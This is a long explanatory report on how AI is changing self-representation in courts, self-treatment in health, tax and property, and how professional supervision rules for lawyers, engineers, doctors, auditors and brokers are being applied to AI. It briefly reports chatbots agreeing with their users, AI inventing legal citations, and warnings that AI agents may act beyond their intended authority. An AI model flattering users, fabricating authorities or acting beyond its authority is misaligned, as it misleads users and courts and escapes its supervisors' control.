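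Critics accept that people draft with AI but doubt that AI is why they went to court. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and the federal government's reduced enforcement of consumer and civil-rights law in 2025. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that pro se filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. He thinks nobody has shown that AI is producing suits that would not otherwise exist.

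The debt explanation fits the federal figures poorly. Georgetown Law itself says that people who fall behind on debts get sued, which would make them defendants, but the growth is among plaintiffs. Debt trouble can also lead people to sue a lender, so it may still contribute. The retreat from enforcement could have added to the 2025 increase, but the pro se share had already jumped in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration. AI is probably a large part of the cause, given the timing, the types of case and the spread across states, but how large is unknown.

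### What AI-flagged complaints look like

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. The share with a pro se plaintiff was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it, and had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The 16.94% figure is close to Shah and Levy's 16.8% partly by coincidence, because Cohen-Sasson averages almost three years and counts only plaintiffs, while Shah and Levy's figure covers one year and both sides.

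Cohen-Sasson then examined the text of 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights and a broad group of other statutory cases. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if it scored high on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI systems overuse. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so the increase in the share of complaints flagged is more useful than the share itself. Among complaints not written on a court form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

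The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.40 in unflagged complaints from the same period. The plaintiff had not appeared in the sample before in 79.4% of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of the others, so habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. The poorest litigants do not explain it either, since flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to come with a fee waiver, and the share of all pro se plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. More women may have been filing, but the difference was borderline and relied on guessing gender from names.

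The flagged complaints did no better in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% of the flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Law360 also reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the rest, but the 6.4% comes from three wins in 47 judgments, so the gap could easily be chance.

Part of the dismissal gap may also be an artefact, because Cohen-Sasson counted only finished cases. AI use grew over the period, so flagged complaints tend to be newer, and if a new case has already finished, a judge probably threw it out early. A fixed window like Shah and Levy's would remove this bias, but Cohen-Sasson did not use one.

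### Why success did not rise with filings

Shah and Levy found that pro se cases end much as they did before AI, at least among those that finish within 180 days.

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The pro se party lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| The pro se party won a judgment | Under 1% | Under 1% |

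These are rates, and the number of cases has grown. Settlements within the window rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records do not show what the settlements were worth, but some of those people presumably got money or a concession that they would not have got without going to court. The average case is therefore no more successful than before, but total success has probably increased.

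The extra cases may be weaker. Cohen-Sasson argues that AI has removed two filters: the labour of writing a complaint, and the lawyer who would have advised against it. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. TechSpot, drawing on the *New York Times*, describes Donald Sauve of Minnesota, who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge in a handwritten complaint. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction, which better writing cannot fix. Three months later Sauve returned, using ChatGPT and Claude, with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings.

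The national figures suggest a more modest decline in quality. About three in ten pro se cases filed in fiscal 2023 to 2025 were in excess of the old average. If judges dismissed the rest at the old rate of 60%, they must have dismissed roughly 70% of the additional cases to bring the overall rate to 63%. That would make the additional cases somewhat weaker than the old ones. AI may also have improved the average complaint while drawing in weaker claims, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

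Difficulty with evidence or trials cannot explain most of the failures, because so many cases end before the defendant even answers. The trouble usually starts with the complaint, which in federal court must state facts that make the claim plausible. Citations do not supply those facts, and often only the plaintiff knows them. AI may also help people with the complaint and then leave them stuck. Levy told Kim that a lawsuit involves much more than drafting. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, described to Law360 a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case, although Tyminski thought a lawyer could have recovered something for her.

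Judges' treatment of unrepresented people is a less convincing explanation. Judges must read pro se filings generously, and AI seems to make that easier. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those litigants write themselves, and that understanding an argument better probably lets her help more. Still, pro se litigants had poor odds long before AI. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Some of those losses may reflect bias or rules that suit professionals, and some may occur because lawyers take the best cases. Nobody has yet tested whether judges discount a filing because it reads like a chatbot's.

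The combination of weaker claims and few supporting facts best explains the pattern, but confirming this would require grading the merits of a sample of cases.

Lawyers also turn down cases for reasons other than merit. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing four universities for alleged racial discrimination after they rejected his son Stanley. Some did not want to take on such well-funded opponents, and others feared threats. Father and son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and in 2026 they partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. This procedural ruling lets part of the case continue without deciding who is right. Strom mentions stories of pro se litigants winning outright with AI, but no database tracks such wins.

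A litigant can also lose by asking for too much. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a store and wanted $700,000, apparently on ChatGPT's advice. Goddard explained the law and suggested a lower amount.

### State courts and other countries

State courts handle most American lawsuits. They receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in roughly three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford University (2026).

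Stanford researchers looked for AI use in four state courts, calibrating their detectors on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from near zero in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that these figures exclude debt-collection cases. Among self-represented plaintiffs in the county, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

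The researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy's federal estimate is less exposed to this problem than it might seem, because their detector flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT, but the detector could still be missing a good deal of AI text.

The evidence from abroad is more limited. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in fiscal 2025–26, up 80% from 477 the year before, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI. In England, an adviser to law firms told the Law Gazette that AI-written material from people without lawyers was "rampant" in the courts, though this was an impression rather than a count.

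### How courts have responded

Many American judges have issued standing orders on AI, and these orders differ. According to the R Street Institute, anyone who files an AI-assisted document in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas must disclose the AI use on its first page, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Lawyers can routinely look up the local rule, but a first-time litigant may not know there is one.

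When courts impose sanctions, it is usually for invented citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports from a public database that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material made up by AI, most of them about people representing themselves. Courts have punished lawyers for the same thing. Fines on people representing themselves were rare until recently. Strom counted at least 24 such fines in the United States between mid-2023 and March 2026, more than half of them since December 2025.

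The largest sanction Strom found shows how little a penalty can achieve. A man suing over the rights to single-character website names kept citing fake cases, even after apologizing, and said he was training five other people to use AI to sue. The judge ordered him to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees. He appealed with a 456-page opening brief.

Courts can also refuse to read everything a litigant files. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one pro se suit, remarking that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Judges have long been able to require a person with a record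 of abusive suits to ask permission before filing again. Such an order restrains one person at a time, so it does little about thousands of newcomers who each file once.

Courts disagree about whether an opponent can demand to see a litigant's chats with an AI system. Kim describes two federal rulings from the same day in February 2026. A court in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT conversations as legal work product, while a court in New York refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with Claude, partly because AI companies can disclose users' data. Braswell favored protection in March. Until higher courts settle the matter, someone who tells a chatbot about the weak points in their case takes a risk they would not normally take with a lawyer.

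Other proposals would have the courts use AI. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warned that cheaper claims could improve access to justice while damaging its delivery, and judges have limited time to review filings. Shah and Levy suggest loosening the guidance that, by their account, bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges and lower courts. Levy would still have humans decide cases.

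In Los Angeles, a Stanford team is working with the Superior Court on tools for people who did not choose to be in court. One would refer self-represented litigants to legal help. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* describes another, which would check default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them. This second tool could protect defendants who have never answered the claim or used a chatbot. The growth in AI-assisted filing has so far done little to help them.

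## Acting for oneself in health, tax, property and research

Most of what people do for themselves never goes before a judge. They treat their own ailments, file tax returns, sell houses and build extensions, and an AI system can help with much of the work. But many of these tasks eventually require something that only another person or an institution can supply.

### Health advice and what people do with it

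American patients can usually download their blood test results, ask a chatbot what they mean and buy non-prescription medicine on their own. Many states also let people order some laboratory tests themselves. Patients cannot get prescription drugs on their own, though Utah's pilots of AI renewals are a narrow exception. Clinics require a clinician's order for most imaging, and surgery requires a surgeon and a hospital willing to let that surgeon operate.

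Many people now use AI to get health information, which needs no permission. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, found in June that 29% of US adults use AI tools for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) describes an earlier poll in which 32% of adults had done so in the past year. That poll reached 1,343 adults in February and March, according to the research firm SSRS, and 16% of them had asked about mental health. One in five users gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason. Care providers are still a much more common source of health information than chatbots. In a Pew survey from October 2025 that PBS cites, about 85% of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, compared with about 20% from chatbots.

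Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people use chatbots' medical advice, which polls can't measure, in a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group on either measure.

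Much of the chatbots' knowledge didn't reach participants, because they left out symptoms that mattered or overlooked a correct suggestion among several wrong ones. The trial used chatbots from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. Still, the trial is a reason not to use a chatbot's exam scores to predict what patients can do with it.

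### Tax returns, house sales and building permits

American taxpayers can prepare their own federal returns without a licence, with as much help from AI as they like. They sign the return under penalty of perjury. If it understates the tax, they owe the difference with interest, and often a 20% penalty if they were careless.

In the United States, a person who prepares other people's tax returns for pay needs an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service and must sign each return. Federal law requires no exam or licence, and only a few states add their own requirements. If the government questions a return, representing the client before the tax authority is largely reserved for lawyers, accountants and federally enrolled agents. Australia restricts preparation too, and lets only registered agents charge for it.

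The difference between acting for oneself and acting for others is sharper in home sales. An American owner can use AI to set the price, write the listing and negotiate with buyers, but anyone who does this for someone else for a fee generally needs a real-estate licence. Even an owner acting alone will usually need a notarized signature on the deed before the county will record it. Before that, a buyer's mortgage lender will probably insist on its own appraisal and title check. The National Association of Realtors, whose members are agents, reports that only around one in twenty American home sales is made by an owner without an agent. The law has long allowed such sales, so a lack of permission can't explain the low number.

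California normally requires a licensed contractor for substantial building work, but it exempts owners who do the work on their own property, with limits on selling it soon afterwards. The owner takes out the building permit and becomes responsible for the job. An AI system can explain the building code, size the beams and help draw the plans. A local inspector must still see the foundations, framing and wiring before the owner covers them, and an owner who covers them too early may have to expose them again. The inspector must also approve the finished building.

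Inspection is a relatively easy requirement for AI-assisted work to meet, because the inspector judges the work and not the qualifications of whoever did it. Better advice therefore makes approval more likely, but it wouldn't help an owner who needed a licence. Australia, by contrast, reserves most electrical work for licensed electricians, even in the owner's own home, so an owner with perfect instructions from a chatbot still has to hire one.

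### A vaccine for one dog

The best-known attempt to go further involved Rosie, a dog in Sydney. In 2024 her vets diagnosed mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery and chemotherapy only slowed it. By June 2025 the vets expected Rosie to live one to six more months, according to the University of New South Wales article *Paul turns to AI to save his dog from terminal cancer* (2025). Her owner, Paul Conyngham, had worked in machine learning for 17 years but had no background in biology.

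The Australian's *Rescue dog Rosie’s cancer shrinks after world-first mRNA vaccine* (2026) reported that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and pointed Conyngham to the university's genomics centre. Martin Smith, who runs the centre, does not usually sequence DNA for private individuals, because they struggle to interpret the results. Conyngham replied that he was a data analyst and would work it out with ChatGPT. Smith agreed, and Conyngham paid $3,000. AI therefore helped with a counterparty barrier by weakening Smith's reason for refusing.

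AI could help find a drug but could not make a company supply it. *The Rosie Protocol* (Conyngham, 2026) describes finding a mutation in a gene that drives this cancer, modelling the mutated protein with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and searching more than a million existing compounds for one that would block it. The search found a match after two weeks of computing, but the compound was patented and the patent holder declined to supply it.

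In August 2025 Conyngham turned to a vaccine. The plan was to select neoantigens, mutated proteins that mark the tumour's cells, and inject messenger RNA (mRNA) carrying the instructions for making them, so that the dog's immune system would learn to attack cells that bear them. Conyngham had been discussing a different type of vaccine with ChatGPT before Deborah Burnett, a UNSW scientist, suggested using mRNA.

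| Step | Who did it | What it depended on | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting and sequencing the DNA | The Garvan Institute and UNSW | The laboratories' agreement, and a fee | Not given |
| Choosing seven targets and designing the vaccine | Conyngham, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and advice from scientists | Nobody's permission | About two months |
| Making the vaccine | UNSW's RNA Institute | The laboratory's agreement | About six weeks |
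| Writing an ethics application | Conyngham, with chatbots | A committee to approve it | Three months |
| Injecting the dog | Vets at the University of Queensland | An existing animal-ethics approval | First dose in December 2025, booster in February 2026 |

Conyngham told The Australian that the red tape was harder than creating the vaccine. The application was 100 pages long and, by Conyngham's count, took 120 hours. UNSW could make the vaccine but had no process for a trial of this kind, and setting one up would have taken until mid-2026. Conyngham instead relied on another team's authorization. Mari Maeda, who founded a canine cancer charity, put Conyngham in touch with Rachel Allavena at the University of Queensland. According to the UQ School of Veterinary Science's *Veterinary Science Newsletter* (2026), Allavena's team already had ethics approval to treat dogs with skin cancers using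 vaccines made from the dogs' own tumours.

The rules probably delayed Rosie's treatment less than the quotation suggests. Only about four months passed between the idea and the first injection, and most of that time went to design and manufacture. In *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, Roberts also describes the application and the manufacturing as overlapping. Without Allavena's approval, though, the wait could have lasted well into 2026, longer than the vets had expected Rosie to live.

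Rosie improved quickly. A tumour the size of a tennis ball shrank by half, and the Queensland vets called the remission substantial but incomplete. Nobody can say how much the vaccine contributed, because Rosie also received a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from holding back the immune system. Pall Thordarson, whose laboratory made the vaccine, told Roberts that the two effects are hard to separate. Egan Peltan, a biochemist quoted in Blaze Media's *We need to face the dark health care reality* (2026), thinks the inhibitor alone is the simplest explanation. His objection is hard to answer with one dog and no comparison. Even if the vaccine did not work, its designer still managed to have it made and given to Rosie.

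The cancer came back after a later operation, and Rosie died. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in August that the next personalized vaccine could not be made in time (*mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了*, 2026).

Conyngham lists several things the chatbots did not do, including collecting the samples, sequencing the DNA, making the vaccine and injecting it. Each of those steps needed a laboratory or a clinic, and the price left out much of the cost. POZ (2026), a health magazine, notes that scientists gave their time and resources, and that one estimate for a personalized vaccine is $100,000 per human patient. An owner with the same chatbot but without Conyngham's skills and persistence might not have got past a refusal from the sequencing centre.

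### When the patient is also the experimenter

People can take more risks with their own bodies than Conyngham could take with a dog. Animal research in Australia needs an ethics committee's approval, but an adult can swallow an untested substance at home without asking anyone.

Money widens the options further. Sid Sijbrandij was running the software company GitLab when he fell ill with bone cancer in 2022, at 43. In The Cancer Letter's *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* (2026), he describes taking charge of his own treatment. He assembled a medical team, had every diagnostic test he could find, used AI where it helped, and is now in remission. A biomedical engineer quoted by Blaze Media called the effort extremely impressive and guessed that it cost tens of millions of dollars. Sijbrandij still depended on doctors, since much of the money presumably went to professionals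 who could order the tests and treatments.

People with less money can buy products that don't require a doctor's order. Websites sell experimental peptides, which are short protein-like molecules, in vials labelled for research use only, and a customer can ask a chatbot how much to inject. American drug law mainly regulates the sellers. Nobody knows how many customers dose themselves on AI advice.

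Doctors have documented at least one serious poisoning after a conversation with a chatbot. In 2025 a team in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, an ordinary chemical he had bought online, in place of table salt. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide as food or had mentioned it as a substitute for another purpose, such as cleaning.

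The man's mistake harmed his own health. When a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient may have a malpractice claim and the doctor's insurer may pay it, but people who treat themselves have no prescriber to sue. They could sue the AI company, but would have to show what the chatbot told them and that the advice caused the injury. A seller whose label forbids human use can point to that warning in its defence. Self-treatment can also affect others, including the insurer that pays for the hospital stay. Misused antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, which is one reason to require a prescription even when the patient accepts the risk.

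### Where self-help stops

Across these cases, the law gives people the most freedom when they bear the consequences themselves. A taxpayer who follows bad advice pays the penalty, and an owner who prices a house too low loses the difference. The law also lets people read their own blood tests, even though someone who misreads one may get sicker.

Controlled goods are the clearest exception. The patient bears most of the risk of a prescription drug too, but accepting that risk isn't enough to get the drug, because the state restricts the supply. A patent has a similar effect, except that the owner controls access rather than the state. Conyngham was willing to try the compound on Rosie, but its owner could refuse to provide it.

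People may also do less for themselves when someone else could be hurt or misled. Faulty wiring can start a fire that harms the neighbors or a family that buys the home ten years later, which helps explain why California inspectors check wiring and Australian law reserves the work for electricians. Public registers also protect strangers. A buyer relies on land records without having met the previous owners, so the recorder can't take a seller's word for who signed.

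The rules do not always follow this pattern. Federal law lets almost anyone prepare a stranger's tax return for money, although a bad preparer can do a client serious damage. Risk, history and lobbying all shape the boundaries, as they did with legal advice.

Better AI lets people do more alone, and it may help them find or persuade someone who has the necessary authority. They need more of that authority once they act for others. Conyngham, for example, has since founded a company, Gamgee, to make vaccines for other people's dogs. According to Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), the company is running clinical studies in Australia with veterinary cancer specialists, who help decide which dogs are eligible, and is working with regulators on a route to approval through the US Department of Agriculture.

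## Supervising AI as an unlicensed assistant

The law lets licence holders delegate some of their work to people without a licence, provided a licensed person supervises the work and answers for it. Under this arrangement, paralegals draft contracts, medical assistants give injections and junior engineers run calculations. Since 2023, American regulators have mostly treated generative AI the same way, as another unlicensed assistant.

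### The rule for human assistants

For American lawyers, the starting point is Model Rule 5.3, an American Bar Association (ABA) template that states adopt with their own changes. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) is one state's version. Partners must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep assistants' conduct compatible with lawyers' duties, and anyone who directly supervises an assistant must make similar efforts for that person. A lawyer who orders or knowingly approves an assistant's misconduct is responsible for it. Under the ABA's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a manager or supervisor is also responsible if they learn of the misconduct while there is still time to limit the damage and take no reasonable action.

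Lawyers therefore face discipline for poor supervision, not automatically for an assistant's mistake, although a client may still be able to sue the firm for an employee's negligence. Douglas Richmond explains that without the rule, lawyers could escape their ethical duties by having lay assistants break them instead. Like AI systems, these assistants do not face professional discipline, and the official comment to Maine's version, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, says supervisors should take this and their lack of legal training into account.

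A lawyer keeps some responsibilities no matter how good the assistant is. The ABA's guidelines on paralegals bar lawyers from delegating responsibility for taking on a client, setting the fee or giving a client a legal opinion. A paralegal can draft the opinion, but the lawyer must adopt it. In federal court, a lawyer must also sign a represented party's filings, and the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts.

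### Extending the rule to generative AI

Rule 5.3 was an awkward fit for software because it was worded for assistants whom lawyers employ. In 2012 the ABA changed the last word of the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance", mainly with outside contractors and online services in mind. The Arkansas Supreme Court (2025) proposed a paragraph allowing lawyers to use "non-human assistance" but providing that doing so "does not excuse or mitigate" a violation. It later adopted the paragraph, along with the ABA's change of title, in *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct*.

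The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is only advisory, but it covers each stage of a job.

Before delegating a task to an AI tool, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what that tool can and cannot do and what happens to the data entered into it. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The firm's managers must set a policy on permitted uses and train the staff.

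During the work, the lawyer handles the parts that call for professional judgment. An AI system may produce the analysis behind the lawyer's advice or the first draft of a contract, but it may not advise the client or negotiate the client's claim on its own.

Afterwards the lawyer checks the output, corrects any false statement that has already reached a court, and bills only for the time spent. For example, under the Rhode Island Supreme Court's interim guidelines, which a committee of the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) had on its July agenda, a lawyer who uses AI to cut a two-hour job to one hour can bill for one hour.

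The opinion allows less than a complete check in some cases. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts can compare a sample of the summaries with the originals and, if they are accurate, need not check all the rest. Tools built for lawyers may also need less checking if the lawyer has had good experience with them. That second suggestion looks generous now, because UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found leading AI legal research tools produced hallucinations (invented or false output) at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer can't tell whether they do from how they are labeled.

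State courts have since put similar ideas into their own rules. Under the Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), in force since January 8, relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty of independent judgment. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's court rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

California has had trouble deciding how much checking to require. In March 2026 its state bar proposed that lawyers must independently review and verify any AI output. The revised *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (State Bar of California, 2026) calls instead for professional judgment about every aspect of using AI, but keeps the explicit duty to verify legal authorities that the lawyer cites. Jonathan Morris (2026), commenting on the draft, approved of its premise that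 AI changes how lawyers work but not who is responsible. The new wording is easier to comply with, since few lawyers would verify every sentence of a long summary, but it gives a disciplinary board a less definite standard for judging them.

### Engineers, doctors, auditors and brokers

Engineering boards require an engineer who seals plans to have been in "responsible charge" of them, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean active involvement from conception to completion. In its view, an engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not qualify.

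The society's ethics board applied this standard to AI in its Case 24-02, about a hypothetical engineer who used AI to write a report and draft plans. The board largely accepted the use of AI for the report, which the engineer had checked thoroughly. But the engineer gave the plans only a cursory review, and they had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge. A harder case would be an AI system that produces a sound design for a whole bridge from one request, because the engineer would have had no design process to be in charge of. A lawyer, by contrast, can adopt a good draft from any source after checking it.

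Medicine treats AI more as equipment than as staff. In Texas, for example, a doctor may delegate a medical act to a properly trained person if a prudent doctor would consider that sound, and remains responsible for what the person does. A separate Texas law, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within their licence, review the records it creates and tell their patients. Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters unless a licensed provider reads and reviews them first, so clinics have a reason to supervise AI but are not required to.

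Auditing offers a useful precedent because auditors have long relied on people who know more than they do. The partner in charge usually directs the audit team and reviews its work, more closely where the risk of error is high or the staff are inexperienced. But an auditor who hires an actuary to value a pension plan probably can't redo the valuation. The federal audit regulator's standards require the auditor to assess the specialist's skill and objectivity and evaluate the data, assumptions and methods. The regulator's updated standards on computer analysis of data, which apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, leave the auditor responsible for judging whether the evidence is reliable.

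Supervision in stockbroking already depends more on systems than on reading every message. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, requires firms to have written procedures and appoint qualified supervisors, but it lets them review many emails and trades according to risk. In 2024, FINRA told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its December 2025 oversight report, it also warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority.

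### When the assistant is faster or more skilled

These arrangements assume that the supervisor can judge the work, that the assistant responds to instruction and correction, and that the assistant has something to lose.

Supervisors can catch some AI errors more easily than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, even if the AI is the better researcher. But to find an unfavourable precedent that a brief leaves out, a supervisor has to redo the research, because nothing in the brief points to it. As AI improves, more of the remaining errors will probably be this hard to catch, and supervisors who disagree with the AI will be wrong more often. For example, a doctor who overrules an AI that is better at diagnosis may make the patient's care worse.

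One way out is to judge the assistant's record instead of each piece of work, as auditors do with specialists. Opinion 512's sampling of contract summaries works this way, but a small sample proves little. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 summaries at random and finds no errors. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

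(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

which gives a p of almost 6%. In a set of 2,000 summaries, more than 100 could still be wrong. The sample also tells the lawyer nothing about a new model that the vendor brings in the following week.

AI systems take instruction readily and often fix a mistake as soon as the user points it out, but the correction may not last. A paralegal reprimanded for inventing a citation is unlikely to do it again, while a chatbot may do so in the next conversation. AI agents can also act too quickly for a supervisor to step in. Rule 5.3 makes supervisors responsible if they learn of misconduct in time to limit the damage and fail to act. A person's mistakes usually leave some time to act, but an agent that sends a hundred emails in a minute leaves almost none, so the firm has to rely mainly on the supervision it set up beforehand.

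A Colorado Bar Association task force, whose findings were on the same Colorado Supreme Court committee's agenda, recommends limiting such systems' access, requiring human approval for certain steps and logging activity. It worries that a compromised or misdirected agent could appear to act with the firm's authority, because it works through the firm's accounts.

Supervision of unlicensed assistants assumes that the assistant has something to lose. Human assistants may be outside professional discipline, but they can lose a job or a reference, and someone they harm can sue them, so they have a reason to ask when they are unsure. An AI system has no job or money at risk, however skilled it is. Its developer does, but software contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover. Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide mistakes, so having something to lose does not always make an assistant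 safer. The difference matters less if the AI is hardly ever wrong, but a supervisor who has trouble judging its work will also have trouble knowing how often it is wrong.

### Penalties for invented citations

As with self-represented litigants, courts have punished lawyers mainly for invented citations, which a judge can easily check. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in federal court in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer not admitted to practise in that court, researched a brief with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking the cases. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist.

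In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the cases after the other side challenged them and by submitting copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Charlotin's public database of such decisions held 719 by January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), and 1,455 on May 17. The legal-software company Vaquill reports that it held 2,184 by October 10, of which 1,492 were American. That is about five new entries a day since May, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October.

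These numbers don't measure how often lawyers fail to supervise AI, because most entries involve pro se litigants, and the count leaves out errors that no court noticed. No one knows how many filings AI helped to write, either. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier, so the count could keep rising even if each user became more careful.

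Fines on lawyers are often a few thousand dollars. In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose papers included 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court was not impressed and fined the lawyer $5,000 for the misconduct involving AI, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Some courts are more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which the federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of bad citations and wanted sanctions.

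Other courts have imposed much more than a small fine. In Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay the opponents who had uncovered the false citations. On November 24, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely for dishonesty about four invented cases, among other violations. She also owed more than $647,000 in judgments over neglected clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The invented cases alone may not have led to her suspension.

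### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blaming the nearest human for an automated system's failure can be unjust. Elish compares the system's operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

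One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude before they had to take over in an emergency.

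Most invented citations fit this description poorly. Schwartz and LoDuca had limited access to federal cases, but they could have gone to a law library, and they did not have to file a brief they had not checked.

Some later cases come closer. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in one brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The judge did not fine the third, the local lawyer on the case, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

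Courts have even admonished lawyers for not noticing fake AI-generated citations in the other side's filings, according to an ABA Journal report that Currier (2026) quotes.

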